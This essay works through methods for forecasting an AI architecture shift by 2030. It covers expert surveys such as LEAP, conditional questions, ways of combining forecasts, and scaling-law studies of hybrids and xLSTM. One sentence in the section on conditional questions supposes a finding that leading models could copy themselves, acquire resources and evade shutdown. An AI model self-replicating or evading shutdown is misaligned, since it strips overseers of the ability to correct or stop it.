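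LEAP had a subtler problem with what one of its questions measured. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prizewinning novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute's report first presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

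*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, a 2025 forum post by titotal, distinguishes the probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who will choose it. The survey asked for the third, but the LEAP report's main text described the answers as the first, and a footnote described them as the second.

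These can be very different numbers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% probability. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if she turns out to be right about such a future, and 20% to choose it otherwise. The average share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If the institute scores answers by squared error, as titotal says it does, her best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress. Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread the question.

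Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), compares it to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100% because that is the most likely result. But under squared-error scoring, her best answer is her own probability, 51%. The institute's question could also have drawn out panellists' probabilities if they were sure to agree in 2030 and everyone understood the scoring. Neither condition was likely to hold for a judgement as loose as "rapid progress".

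By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, and that a vote gives it something to score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued for adding intersubjective measures like this to ordinary accuracy scores. Karger also argued that when people's own views are fixed, their forecasts of their peers' views are useful. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens but may still predict the other experts' votes well.

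titotal accepts that scoreable questions have value, and suggests asking for the probability directly and then adding a question about the panel. That seems right, because an answer about the panel alone can't distinguish a person who expects rapid progress from one who expects the panel to misjudge it. For an architecture shift, the organiser can ask directly and still score the answers, because the criteria let a judge count layers. A vote makes more sense for a question like Metaculus's one on "high-impact" research, where no such count is possible.

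### The dispute over three scenarios

The correction does not address Bouchard's original complaint. The survey offered only three scenarios, and even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, making songs as good as a major label's, and running household robots that could load a dishwasher. Bouchard considered this extremely ambitious for the slowest option. Respondents might take it as a sign of what the organisers thought normal and raise their own expectations. Metaculus forecasters, whom Bouchard regards as optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

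One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered any slower future. Adding scenarios would have made a long question longer, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range. Some people had objected that AI had already reached the slow scenario, while Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. If readers can disagree that much about a scenario, its label is a poor guide to what their answers mean.

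The "best match" rule let respondents who expected slower progress than any scenario described choose the closest one, but the listed scenarios may still have anchored responses. Measuring that effect would require a second version of the question that included a near-stagnation scenario. Asking about architectures with the options "hybrids lead", "attention-free models lead" and "an unknown design leads" would create the same problem, which a yes-or-no question with written criteria avoids.

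### Splitting the event into steps

People often find it easier to judge parts of an event than the whole. For an architecture shift, someone must have a suitable idea in time, the idea must work at scale, and the leading developers must adopt it before the deadline. The probability of all three is

P(idea) × P(works at scale, given the idea) × P(adoption, given both)

With illustrative values of 50%, 40% and 50%, the result is 10%, half the starting figure. Adding 15 points to each value gives 65% × 55% × 65%, or 23%. An expert would struggle to justify choosing 50% over 65% for a step like the first, yet changing all three values by that much more than doubles the result.

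Experts can easily overlook the words "given the idea". Suppose the field is equally likely to be in either of two conditions. In the favourable one, good alternatives to attention exist and laboratories want them, so the three steps have probabilities of 80%, 65% and 80%. In the unfavourable one, the probabilities are 20%, 15% and 20%. An expert who judges each step separately will average the two conditions and get 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 10%. But the true probability is the average of the two products, 41.6% and 0.6%, or about 21%.

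The separate answers go wrong because each success is evidence that the field is in the favourable condition. Once a suitable idea has appeared, the probability that it works at scale rises from 40% to 55%. Once it has worked at scale, the probability of adoption is 77%. An organiser can reduce the error by asking the panellist to imagine in some detail that the earlier steps have happened, and only then asking about the next.

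The steps may also leave out a route that needs no new idea, such as gradually removing attention layers from hybrids. If this had an independent 8% chance of happening by 2030, the total would rise from 10% to about 17%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the method on a much larger scale. They entered the essay in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave each of ten steps a probability that assumes the earlier ones have succeeded:

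| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Developers invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
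| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Only the 16% looks extreme, and the geometric mean of the steps is 58%. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The geometric mean would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 92% for it to reach 45%. Adding ten percentage points to every step, capped at 100%, raises the product almost sixfold, to 2.3%.

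Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they consider both objections. On correlated steps, they say their figures already assume a world on its way to AGI. They expect such a world to build chip factories much faster than today's, which raises one probability, but also to have more regulation and a greater risk of war, which lowers others. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that conditioning always raises the product. However, they don't condition every figure this way. Their figure for depressions combines a rate of one every 200 years with a 50% chance that a depression would cause enough delay, and it isn't adjusted for the peaceful world that the earlier steps describe. Correcting this would make almost no difference, since even a 100% chance of avoiding such a delay would leave the overall probability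 at about 0.4%.

To the objection that their steps miss some routes, they reply that the steps are generic and don't assume a particular algorithm. The second step still seems open to challenge. They argue that AGI would have to learn faster than people, because many skills take people years to learn from feedback that comes one step at a time. But if the algorithms came early enough, a system might learn a job once at a human pace, and its owner could then copy it.

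Small errors in the ten judgements make the 0.4% very uncertain, so it is useful mainly for showing how demanding the contest's definition is. The authors say it is much lower than their intuition would otherwise suggest. An organiser who sees a gap like that should ask the expert to reconsider both answers. Three steps are enough for an architecture shift. Before changing her direct estimate, a panellist who says 20% directly but 10% in steps should check whether she missed a route or estimated a step's probability without taking the earlier steps into account.

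### Conditional questions

An organiser can also ask forecasters how their estimates would change if another event happened first. METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute". If a new model uses twice as much computation as an old one, and its better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The survey asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

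Participants then assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. This narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concluded that such evidence would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

If we treat the two superforecaster figures as one person's beliefs, they imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, since the odds rose from 8/92 to 18/82. For the experts, the ratio is 1.03. But group medians don't have to behave like one person's beliefs, and the experts' median could stay still while individuals moved in opposite directions.

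Other conditions were less useful. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, hardly changed anyone's forecast because many participants already expected AI to reach them by 2027. Assuming a threefold acceleration also did not close the gap between experts and superforecasters on extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. Without that assumption, the experts' median forecasts for these events were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Many experts took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extremes.

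METR calls the results suggestive, and the sample was too small to support firmer conclusions. The experts did not represent AI researchers in general (only one had a doctorate in computer science), and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Some also seem to have interpreted "acceleration" differently, although the organisers defined it carefully. The 20% and 8% are therefore weak evidence about the pace of AI. They are also not estimates for a new architecture, because better data or more computation could cause the same acceleration.

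A good condition should be both informative and reasonably likely. In the later project with 22 people, those worried about AI put the risk of extinction at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. A finding by an independent body such as METR that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold, to 1%. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Karger told Rodriguez that even the best short-term question would, on average, close only about one point of the 25-point gap. To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and produced 75 forecasting questions (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

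For an architecture shift, the condition might be that by the end of 2027 a model with less than 5% attention layers ranks among the 20 best on the chosen index. The organiser would ask how likely that is, and how likely the shift is with and without it. Suppose a panellist gives the condition a 25% chance, and puts the shift at 50% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall probability should be

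0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

If she had also given the shift a 35% chance when asked directly, at least one of her four numbers would have to change.

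## Reading and combining forecasts that disagree

Panellists estimating the chance of an architecture shift by the end of 2030 might give answers anywhere from 1% to 50%. Common methods of combining forecasts can turn the same five answers into results as different as 5% and 16%. The right method depends on why the panellists disagree. No large panel has directly forecast an architecture shift or a breakthrough in sample efficiency, so the evidence on expert disagreement comes from related questions.

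### The nearest surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute listed seven weaknesses of AI systems and asked the LEAP panel to forecast what percentage of its experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that each was a serious limitation of the best systems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Of these, 120 were computer scientists or worked in industry, and the rest were economists and policy researchers.

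| Weakness | Median forecast | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what it doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Generalisation to unfamiliar tasks | 50% | 25–60% |
| Embodiment, or working in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
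| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

These are forecasts of how a panel will vote, not of whether someone will solve the problem, and titotal's objection to the survey's "rapid progress" question applies here too. An expert might answer 50% for generalisation because she is sure the panel will split evenly, or because she expects a nearly unanimous vote but can't tell which way it will go.

Generalisation is also only weakly connected to sample efficiency. Developers could improve generalisation just by adding data, and sample efficiency could increase tenfold while most of the panel still complained about generalisation.

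The experts seem to have judged each weakness separately. Their medians range from 20% to 55%, while those of the 1,022 public participants all fall between 25% and 35%. Many of the public participants may have applied one general opinion of AI to the whole list.

### What the written reasons imply

The panellists' explanations address architecture more directly than their numbers do. Those who expected few complaints in 2030 tended to think that more computation, parameters and data would improve reasoning, memory and robotics. Those who expected many often thought the weaknesses were connected, and some wrote that only entirely new architectures would solve them.

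The split between optimists and pessimists varied by weakness. Most people thought engineers could fix long-term memory, for instance by giving models databases to consult, though some doubted that a system could soon work on something for years as a human expert does. Pessimists about generalisation tended to blame the underlying architecture. Few people were optimistic about metacognition. One panellist did not know how to solve it with reinforcement learning and thought it needed "serious fundamental advances".

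If anything, these remarks are evidence against an architecture shift by 2030. If a panellist believes that only a new architecture can fix generalisation, and expects most of the panel to call it a serious problem in 2030, she evidently doubts that the best systems will use a suitable architecture by then.

"New architecture" can also mean more than a change of layers. In the same wave's question about mathematics, several forecasters were thinking of neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network in such a system could be an ordinary transformer, and a judge who counted attention layers would then find no shift.

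### AGI forecasts and the AAAI survey

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave gives no figures for that question, but it does give dates for AGI under a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

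The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% suggests a probability of about 20% by 2039, although the product of two medians may not match any one expert's view. These figures are little help in forecasting a change of architecture, because AGI could come from a larger transformer, and a more efficient design could replace the transformer without producing AGI.

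The next two waves, from May to July 2026, covered the risks and benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, include no question on either breakthrough.

A better-known figure comes from a study published in March 2025, for which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, surveyed its community. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows this to language models. The survey question covered every current approach, which could include reinforcement learning, state-space models and hybrids as well as transformers.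 A respondent could therefore doubt that scaling will work without thinking that the transformer is the problem. The question also gave no date.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodiment, where the report warns of self-selection. If the AGI questions attracted similar shares, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people.

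The respondents may also have preferred older methods. Of the participants who gave an estimate, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Academics are worth listening to on this, but they are less likely than laboratory staff to know how the largest training runs are going, and the survey is at least 18 months old.

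The AAAI result and LEAP's 80% are compatible, because a researcher can expect AGI this century from methods that nobody has invented yet. If many researchers think this way, they have a motive to look for alternatives to the transformer. This raises the probability of a shift by 2030 only slightly, since the search can easily take longer than four years.

### Why the answers are so far apart

In the 2025 wave, panellists also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Their answers varied very widely. For 2030, the median expert said 20%, while a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more.

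Some of this gap came from different readings of the event, so two people who agreed completely about mathematics and AI could have given very different answers. Forecasters who gave high probabilities tended to count AI as "substantial help" if it sped up research in any meaningful way. Those who gave low probabilities read the phrase more strictly, and one pointed out that the criteria required a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI. Many of them also cited the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, even though the question was about solving a problem, not winning the prize.

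A single word in the criteria can have the same effect. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A panellist who foresaw the suspension but overlooked the word "initial" would have given too high a probability. An organiser can correct such misreadings by clarifying the criteria and asking again.

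Clarification doesn't help when people have different models of progress. On the Millennium question, high forecasters pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and expected rapid improvement to continue. Many low forecasters started from the fact that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that constant rate, the chance of another solution within five years, with or without help from AI, is 1 − exp(−5/25), or 18%. A forecaster who trusts the recent trend in AI has no reason to stay near 18%.

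Beliefs about the pace of AI also affect answers to many other questions. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2030 a probability of 0.08% assuming slow AI progress and 1% assuming rapid progress. Two experts who agree on both of these probabilities could therefore still differ by up to a factor of 12 in their overall estimates because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

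Forecasts also differ because some of the relevant knowledge is private. In January 2025 the chief executive of DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium problems. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often treated this as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones generally left it out or dismissed it as a corporate claim. Few in either group could inspect the work behind the statement. Outsiders would have even less evidence about an unpublished successor to the transformer.

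Rounding has a smaller effect, except on very low answers such as 1%. All the expert medians in the table of weaknesses are multiples of five. Someone who answers 50% may think the chances are even or may have no idea.

Profession explains little of the disagreement among forecasters. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and these were rarely statistically significant. If an organiser separated a panel's answers by profession, most of the spread would probably remain within each group.

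### Uncertainty within each person

The range of best guesses doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. When the answer is a quantity, LEAP usually asks each forecaster for a middle estimate and for 25th and 75th percentiles, the values the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The institute fits a probability distribution to each person's three answers, then pools the distributions.

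One such question was about the share of US electricity that AI will use in 2040. The experts' middle estimates had a median of 12% and an interquartile range of 8.0% to 19.7%. According to LEAP, the pooled distribution had an interquartile range of 6.3% to 24.1%, about one and a half times as wide. A reader who saw only the first range would underestimate the experts' uncertainty.

Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in such forecasts into two parts:

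total variance = average variance within each person's distribution + variance between people's averages

Across all questions that let panellists express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each panellist's own uncertainty and 51% from differences between panellists. If discussion brought every panellist to the same average forecast but left each as unsure as before, about half the variation would remain.

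This even split does not carry over to a yes-or-no event such as an architecture shift. If the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, a forecaster who gives the event probability p has a within-person variance of p(1 − p). If five panellists answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the average within-person variance is 0.097 and the variance between them is 0.034. Disagreement therefore accounts for only 26% of the total, even though the highest answer is 50 times the lowest. The other 74% comes from each panellist's own uncertainty about whether the event will happen.

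People may also understate their own uncertainty. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, described how readers of his website answered 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. One question was about how the best off-the-shelf AI system would rank in a programming contest. No possible result fell inside more than half of the readers' ranges, so at most half of them could be right, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0% to 100%.

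Carlini found that his readers were overconfident on all the questions. They were not a selected panel, so experts may do better, but the result is a good reason not to trust narrow ranges just because each respondent seems sure.

### Three kinds of average

Suppose the five panellists in the last example were forecasting an architecture shift by the end of 2030 under the broad definition. The numbers are invented, but the pattern of several low answers and one high one is common for unlikely events. The table shows three ways of combining their forecasts and how each result changes if one panellist changes her answer.

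| Method | Original answers | The 50% becomes 90% | The 1% becomes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.6% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.2% | 10.7% | 4.6% |

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five. It is the right method if one panellist has the correct view of the field and the organiser thinks each is equally likely to be that person. The panellist who said 50% contributes 10 of the 15.6 points, so if she misread the criteria, most of the result comes from her mistake. The mean also barely changes if a panellist answers one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred.

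Means also keep a set of exclusive outcomes adding up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues used them for LEAP's questions about AI scenarios, though they mostly reported medians elsewhere. Suppose three panellists divide their probability between no shift, a shift under the narrow definition only, and a shift under both definitions:

| | No shift | Narrow only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 80% | 15% | 5% |
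| Second panellist | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Third panellist | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Mean | 51.7% | 28.3% | 20% |
| Median | 45% | 20% | 5% |

The medians add up to only 70%, although one of the three outcomes must happen.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so a misreading or a careless guess has little effect on it. But real knowledge can also have little effect. If the fifth panellist raised her answer to 90% because she worked at a laboratory that was quietly training a successor to the transformer, the median would stay at 5%.

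For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(1/99 × 1/49 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.077

Odds of 0.077 correspond to a probability of 0.077/1.077, or 7.2%. The method treats a move from 1% to 2% as about as large as a move from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. It makes sense if the panellists have similar evidence and each misjudges its strength by some random factor, since errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel. Its weakness is that very low answers can have a large effect on the result. Changing one answer from 1% to 0.1% lowers the result from 7.2% to 4.6%, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero regardless of the other answers. Since "1%" is often a rounded guess, this sensitivity is a serious drawback for unlikely events.

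The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a laboratory publishes an encouraging result, and all five panellists agree that its likelihood ratio is 2. Everyone's odds double, so the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, and the combined probability rises from 7.2% to 13.3%. The organiser gets the same result by updating each answer before combining them or by updating the combined figure afterwards.

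With the mean, the order of updating and averaging matters. Updating the five answers and then averaging them gives 23.1%, but updating the original mean of 15.6% gives 27.0%. The second figure is higher because it also reflects how the result should change the organiser's trust in each panellist. An encouraging result is more probable on the view of the panellist who said 50% than on that of the panellist who said 1%, so it is evidence that the first understands the field better. Averaging the updated answers with equal weights leaves that evidence out.

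For an architecture shift, the mean seems the best of the three, provided that the organiser first checks the high answers, and a second round is a good time to do so. Much of the disagreement is probably about which view of the field is correct, and one panellist may know something that the others don't. If the organiser doesn't check the high answers, the geometric mean is safer, as long as nobody has answered 0%.

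### Pushing the result away from 50%

All three averages can be too cautious when panellists have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two panellists both start with a 20% probability for the shift, or odds of 1 to 4. Each then hears about a different failed experiment with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Each moves to odds of 1 to 8, or 11%, so any average of the two is also 11%. But someone who knew about both experiments would have odds of

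1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

or a probability of 5.9%. The average has lost the fact that there were two failures.

Forecasters can compensate by extremizing, which means moving the combined probability further from 50%. One simple way is to raise the average odds to a power greater than 1. In this example, 4/3 gives the right answer, since (1/8)^(4/3) = 1/16. Satopää and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in 2014 and found it outperformed several common methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. On such questions, one forecaster may have followed an election while another knew the region's history, so their forecasts drew on different information.

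Extremizing goes wrong when the panellists have the same information. If both had read about the same failed experiment, 11% would already be correct, and extremizing would count the failure twice. AI researchers read many of the same papers and look at the same rankings, so much of their evidence on architectures overlaps. Discussion increases the overlap, because once panellists have exchanged reasons in a Delphi or IDEA exercise, each second-round answer may already include what the others knew. The case for extremizing is therefore stronger for first-round answers.

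Adjusting the average away from 50% can even move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the two experiments had succeeded, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each panellist would have odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, and someone who knew about both successes would have odds of 1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1, or 50%. Raising the average odds to the power of 4/3 would instead lower the probability to 28%, because the adjustment treats answers below 50% as sceptical even though both experiments were good news.

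The error comes from assuming that everyone started at 50%. When the panellists started from some other figure, the organiser should move the result away from that figure:

combined odds = starting odds × (average odds ÷ starting odds)^a

The average is the geometric mean, and the power a is the number of independent pieces of evidence behind the answers. If the panellists all have the same evidence, a is 1 and the result is the geometric mean. If they have entirely separate evidence, a equals the number of panellists. In the example of the two successes, a is 2 and the formula correctly gives even odds.

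With a starting probability of 20%, the formula combines the five answers into 7.2% when a is 1 and 0.07% when a is 5. The result changes a hundredfold depending on how much the panellists' evidence overlaps, and the organiser can only guess at that. With hundreds of past questions, she could try different powers and keep the one that would have worked best. No such record exists for architecture shifts, so leaving the average alone seems wiser than publishing 0.07% based on a guess.

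### Publishing the spread

The five answers above have a mean of 15.6%, but so would five answers that were all close to 15.6%. If the panellists had agreed that closely, asking one more similar person would probably change little. With the actual answers, the organiser could learn a lot by finding out why one panellist said 50% and another said 1%, because one of them may know a fact that would change everyone else's forecast.

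The spread also matters for decisions. Suppose a chip designer plans to prepare for a new architecture if its probability is above 10%. She would prepare if she saw the mean of 15.6%, but not if she saw the median of 5%. If she saw only one of these figures, her decision would depend on which average the organiser chose to report. Seeing all five answers would let her judge whether the high one deserved attention.

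Averages can also hide changes in individual forecasts over time. LEAP asked about AI's impact by 2040 in both its first and eighth waves, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among experts who took part both times, the average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. But the Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. These changes, made by about a quarter of participants, largely cancelled out in the average.

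With a panel of five, the organiser can print every answer beside its reason. For a panel of several hundred, she could give the mean, the median, the quartiles, and the top and bottom tenths, along with the share of answers above thresholds such as 10% and 50%. She should also separate answers that used different definitions before averaging. If the panellist who said 50% was counting hybrids as a new architecture, that panellist was forecasting a different event from the other four, whose mean answer is 7%.

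## Updating on benchmark results

After a panel settles on a forecast, its members must decide how much new results should change it. Much of the news about AI models is benchmark scores, and transformers dominate the rankings. Under the broad definition, which counts hybrids as transformers, they hold the top five places among open models. This dominance is weak evidence in 2026 against an architecture shift by the end of 2030, and becomes strong evidence only as the deadline approaches.

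### What the transformer's lead shows

An old architecture can lead benchmarks right up until a new one overtakes it, so its lead doesn't show whether a shift is near. Recurrent networks, for example, led machine translation just before the transformer appeared.

In the running example, a forecaster gives the shift a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the probability that transformers still lead today is 0.80 if a shift is coming, with the other 0.20 covering cases in which a successor has already taken over. If no shift is coming, the probability is 0.95, with the other 0.05 covering a rival that leads briefly and then falls back. The likelihood ratio for transformers still leading is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. The new odds are 1/4 × 0.84 = 0.21, so the probability falls only to 17%.

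Now suppose transformers still lead at the end of 2028. A successor would have only two years left to overtake them, so in most futures with a shift by 2030 it would already be ahead. If the probability that transformers lead is 0.40 in futures with a shift and still 0.95 in futures without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.42, which lowers the probability of a shift from the original 20% to 9.5%.

The forecaster starts again from 20% because a transformer lead in 2028 almost always implies a transformer lead today. If she applied the second ratio to 17%, she would count today's lead twice and get 8%.

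The 20% has a similar problem, because it came from methods that already use the fact that nothing has replaced the transformer since 2017. A forecaster who relied on them should leave her figure at 20% today and count only what is new in 2028. If transformers still lead then, that result would fit half of the shift futures that fit today's rankings (0.40/0.80) and practically all of the no-shift futures. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, which lowers the 20% to 11%.

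A constant yearly rate gives almost the same answer. If the chance over four years is 20% and no shift happens, the forecast should fall to about 15% at the end of 2027, 11% at the end of 2028 and 5% at the end of 2029. Someone who still says 20% then has roughly quadrupled her estimate of the yearly rate, perhaps without noticing.

### Ten wins by one family

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, and matched the top scores on two older ARC-AGI benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. One model produced all three results, so they all depend on the same training data, budget and architecture. If the developer keeps the architecture secret, we also can't tell from these results which architecture is ahead.

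Treating such results as independent leads to large errors. Ten benchmarks with a ratio of 0.84 each would multiply to 0.18 and cut the running example from 20% to 4%. But once a forecaster knows that transformers lead the first benchmark, she should expect them to lead the others whether or not a shift is coming. If the probability that they lead each further benchmark is 0.98 with a shift coming and 0.99 without one, the other nine results together lower the estimate only from 17% to 16%.

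The benchmark wins of designs with attention also share a cause, which is funding. Laboratories devote most of their computation to these designs, so the designs would probably lead even if an alternative were somewhat better.

### Tests at equal compute

A matched comparison removes this advantage by training both designs on the same data with the same computation. The most informative result would be a lead for the rival design that grows with scale, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM appears to have done.

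*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, which has no attention, with transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The study trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers, with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. xLSTM had lower loss at equal compute, over budgets spanning almost five orders of magnitude. Its layers need less computation to pass information between tokens, so the same compute can train a larger model.

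This result is directly relevant to the broad definition, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers tested a design they had helped develop. Their transformers used full attention in every layer, unlike any of the seven leading open models. The largest run took 8.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 that Manifold's market on pretraining algorithms requires. Average loss is also a poor predictor of whether a model can find one name in a long document.

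*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid on much more text. The hybrid uses the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, but replaces the sliding-window layers, three-quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers. Nearly everything else stayed the same, and the hybrid was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. These gains in sample efficiency, about 2-fold and 1.5-fold, are smaller than the Slowrun's tenfold gain but come from a far larger scale. However, the hybrid was worse at code and general questions until a later stage of training.

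It is less clear that the advantage grows. Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, up to a billion parameters, and fitted scaling curves to them. The curves imply that the hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at a billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. But the fitted exponents, which control how fast loss falls with scale, were statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers gave every design the same exponent, 0.22, the coefficient on data was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with no overlap between the confidence intervals. If the other terms are equal, that implies a constant saving of

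(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.8

at every scale. The evidence on compute is weaker still. At 10^22 operations the hybrid's projected loss was about 0.04 lower, but the 95% interval ran from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

The same study included a version with no attention at all. On the fitted curves, it needs about 22% more tokens than the transformer at a billion parameters, but about 40% fewer at 70 billion. If another team confirmed that reversal in a large run, it would be strong evidence for a shift under the broad definition. For now, the reversal is an extrapolation to models 70 times larger than any the researchers used to fit the curves.

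### Replication and adoption

Other teams have only partly confirmed the advantage of hybrids. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports fitted curves on which hybrids consistently beat pure attention at equal compute. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six hybrids with a full-attention transformer and found nearly identical loss curves. Its models had fewer than 700 million parameters, and the hybrids kept full attention in half their layers, which may explain the disagreement with Merrill and colleagues.

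Qiao and colleagues also found a reason why developers might keep some attention layers. When they limited the full-attention layers to roughly the last 2,000 tokens, predictions that depended on distant text got much worse. Applying the same limit to the other layers hardly changed those predictions. In a test by Merrill and colleagues, a purely recurrent model recalled one bit from a list of 128 correctly 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, while the transformer was almost perfect. The success of hybrids therefore makes a shift more likely under the narrow definition. But if a few attention layers do work that the others can't, that is a reason to doubt a shift under the broad definition.

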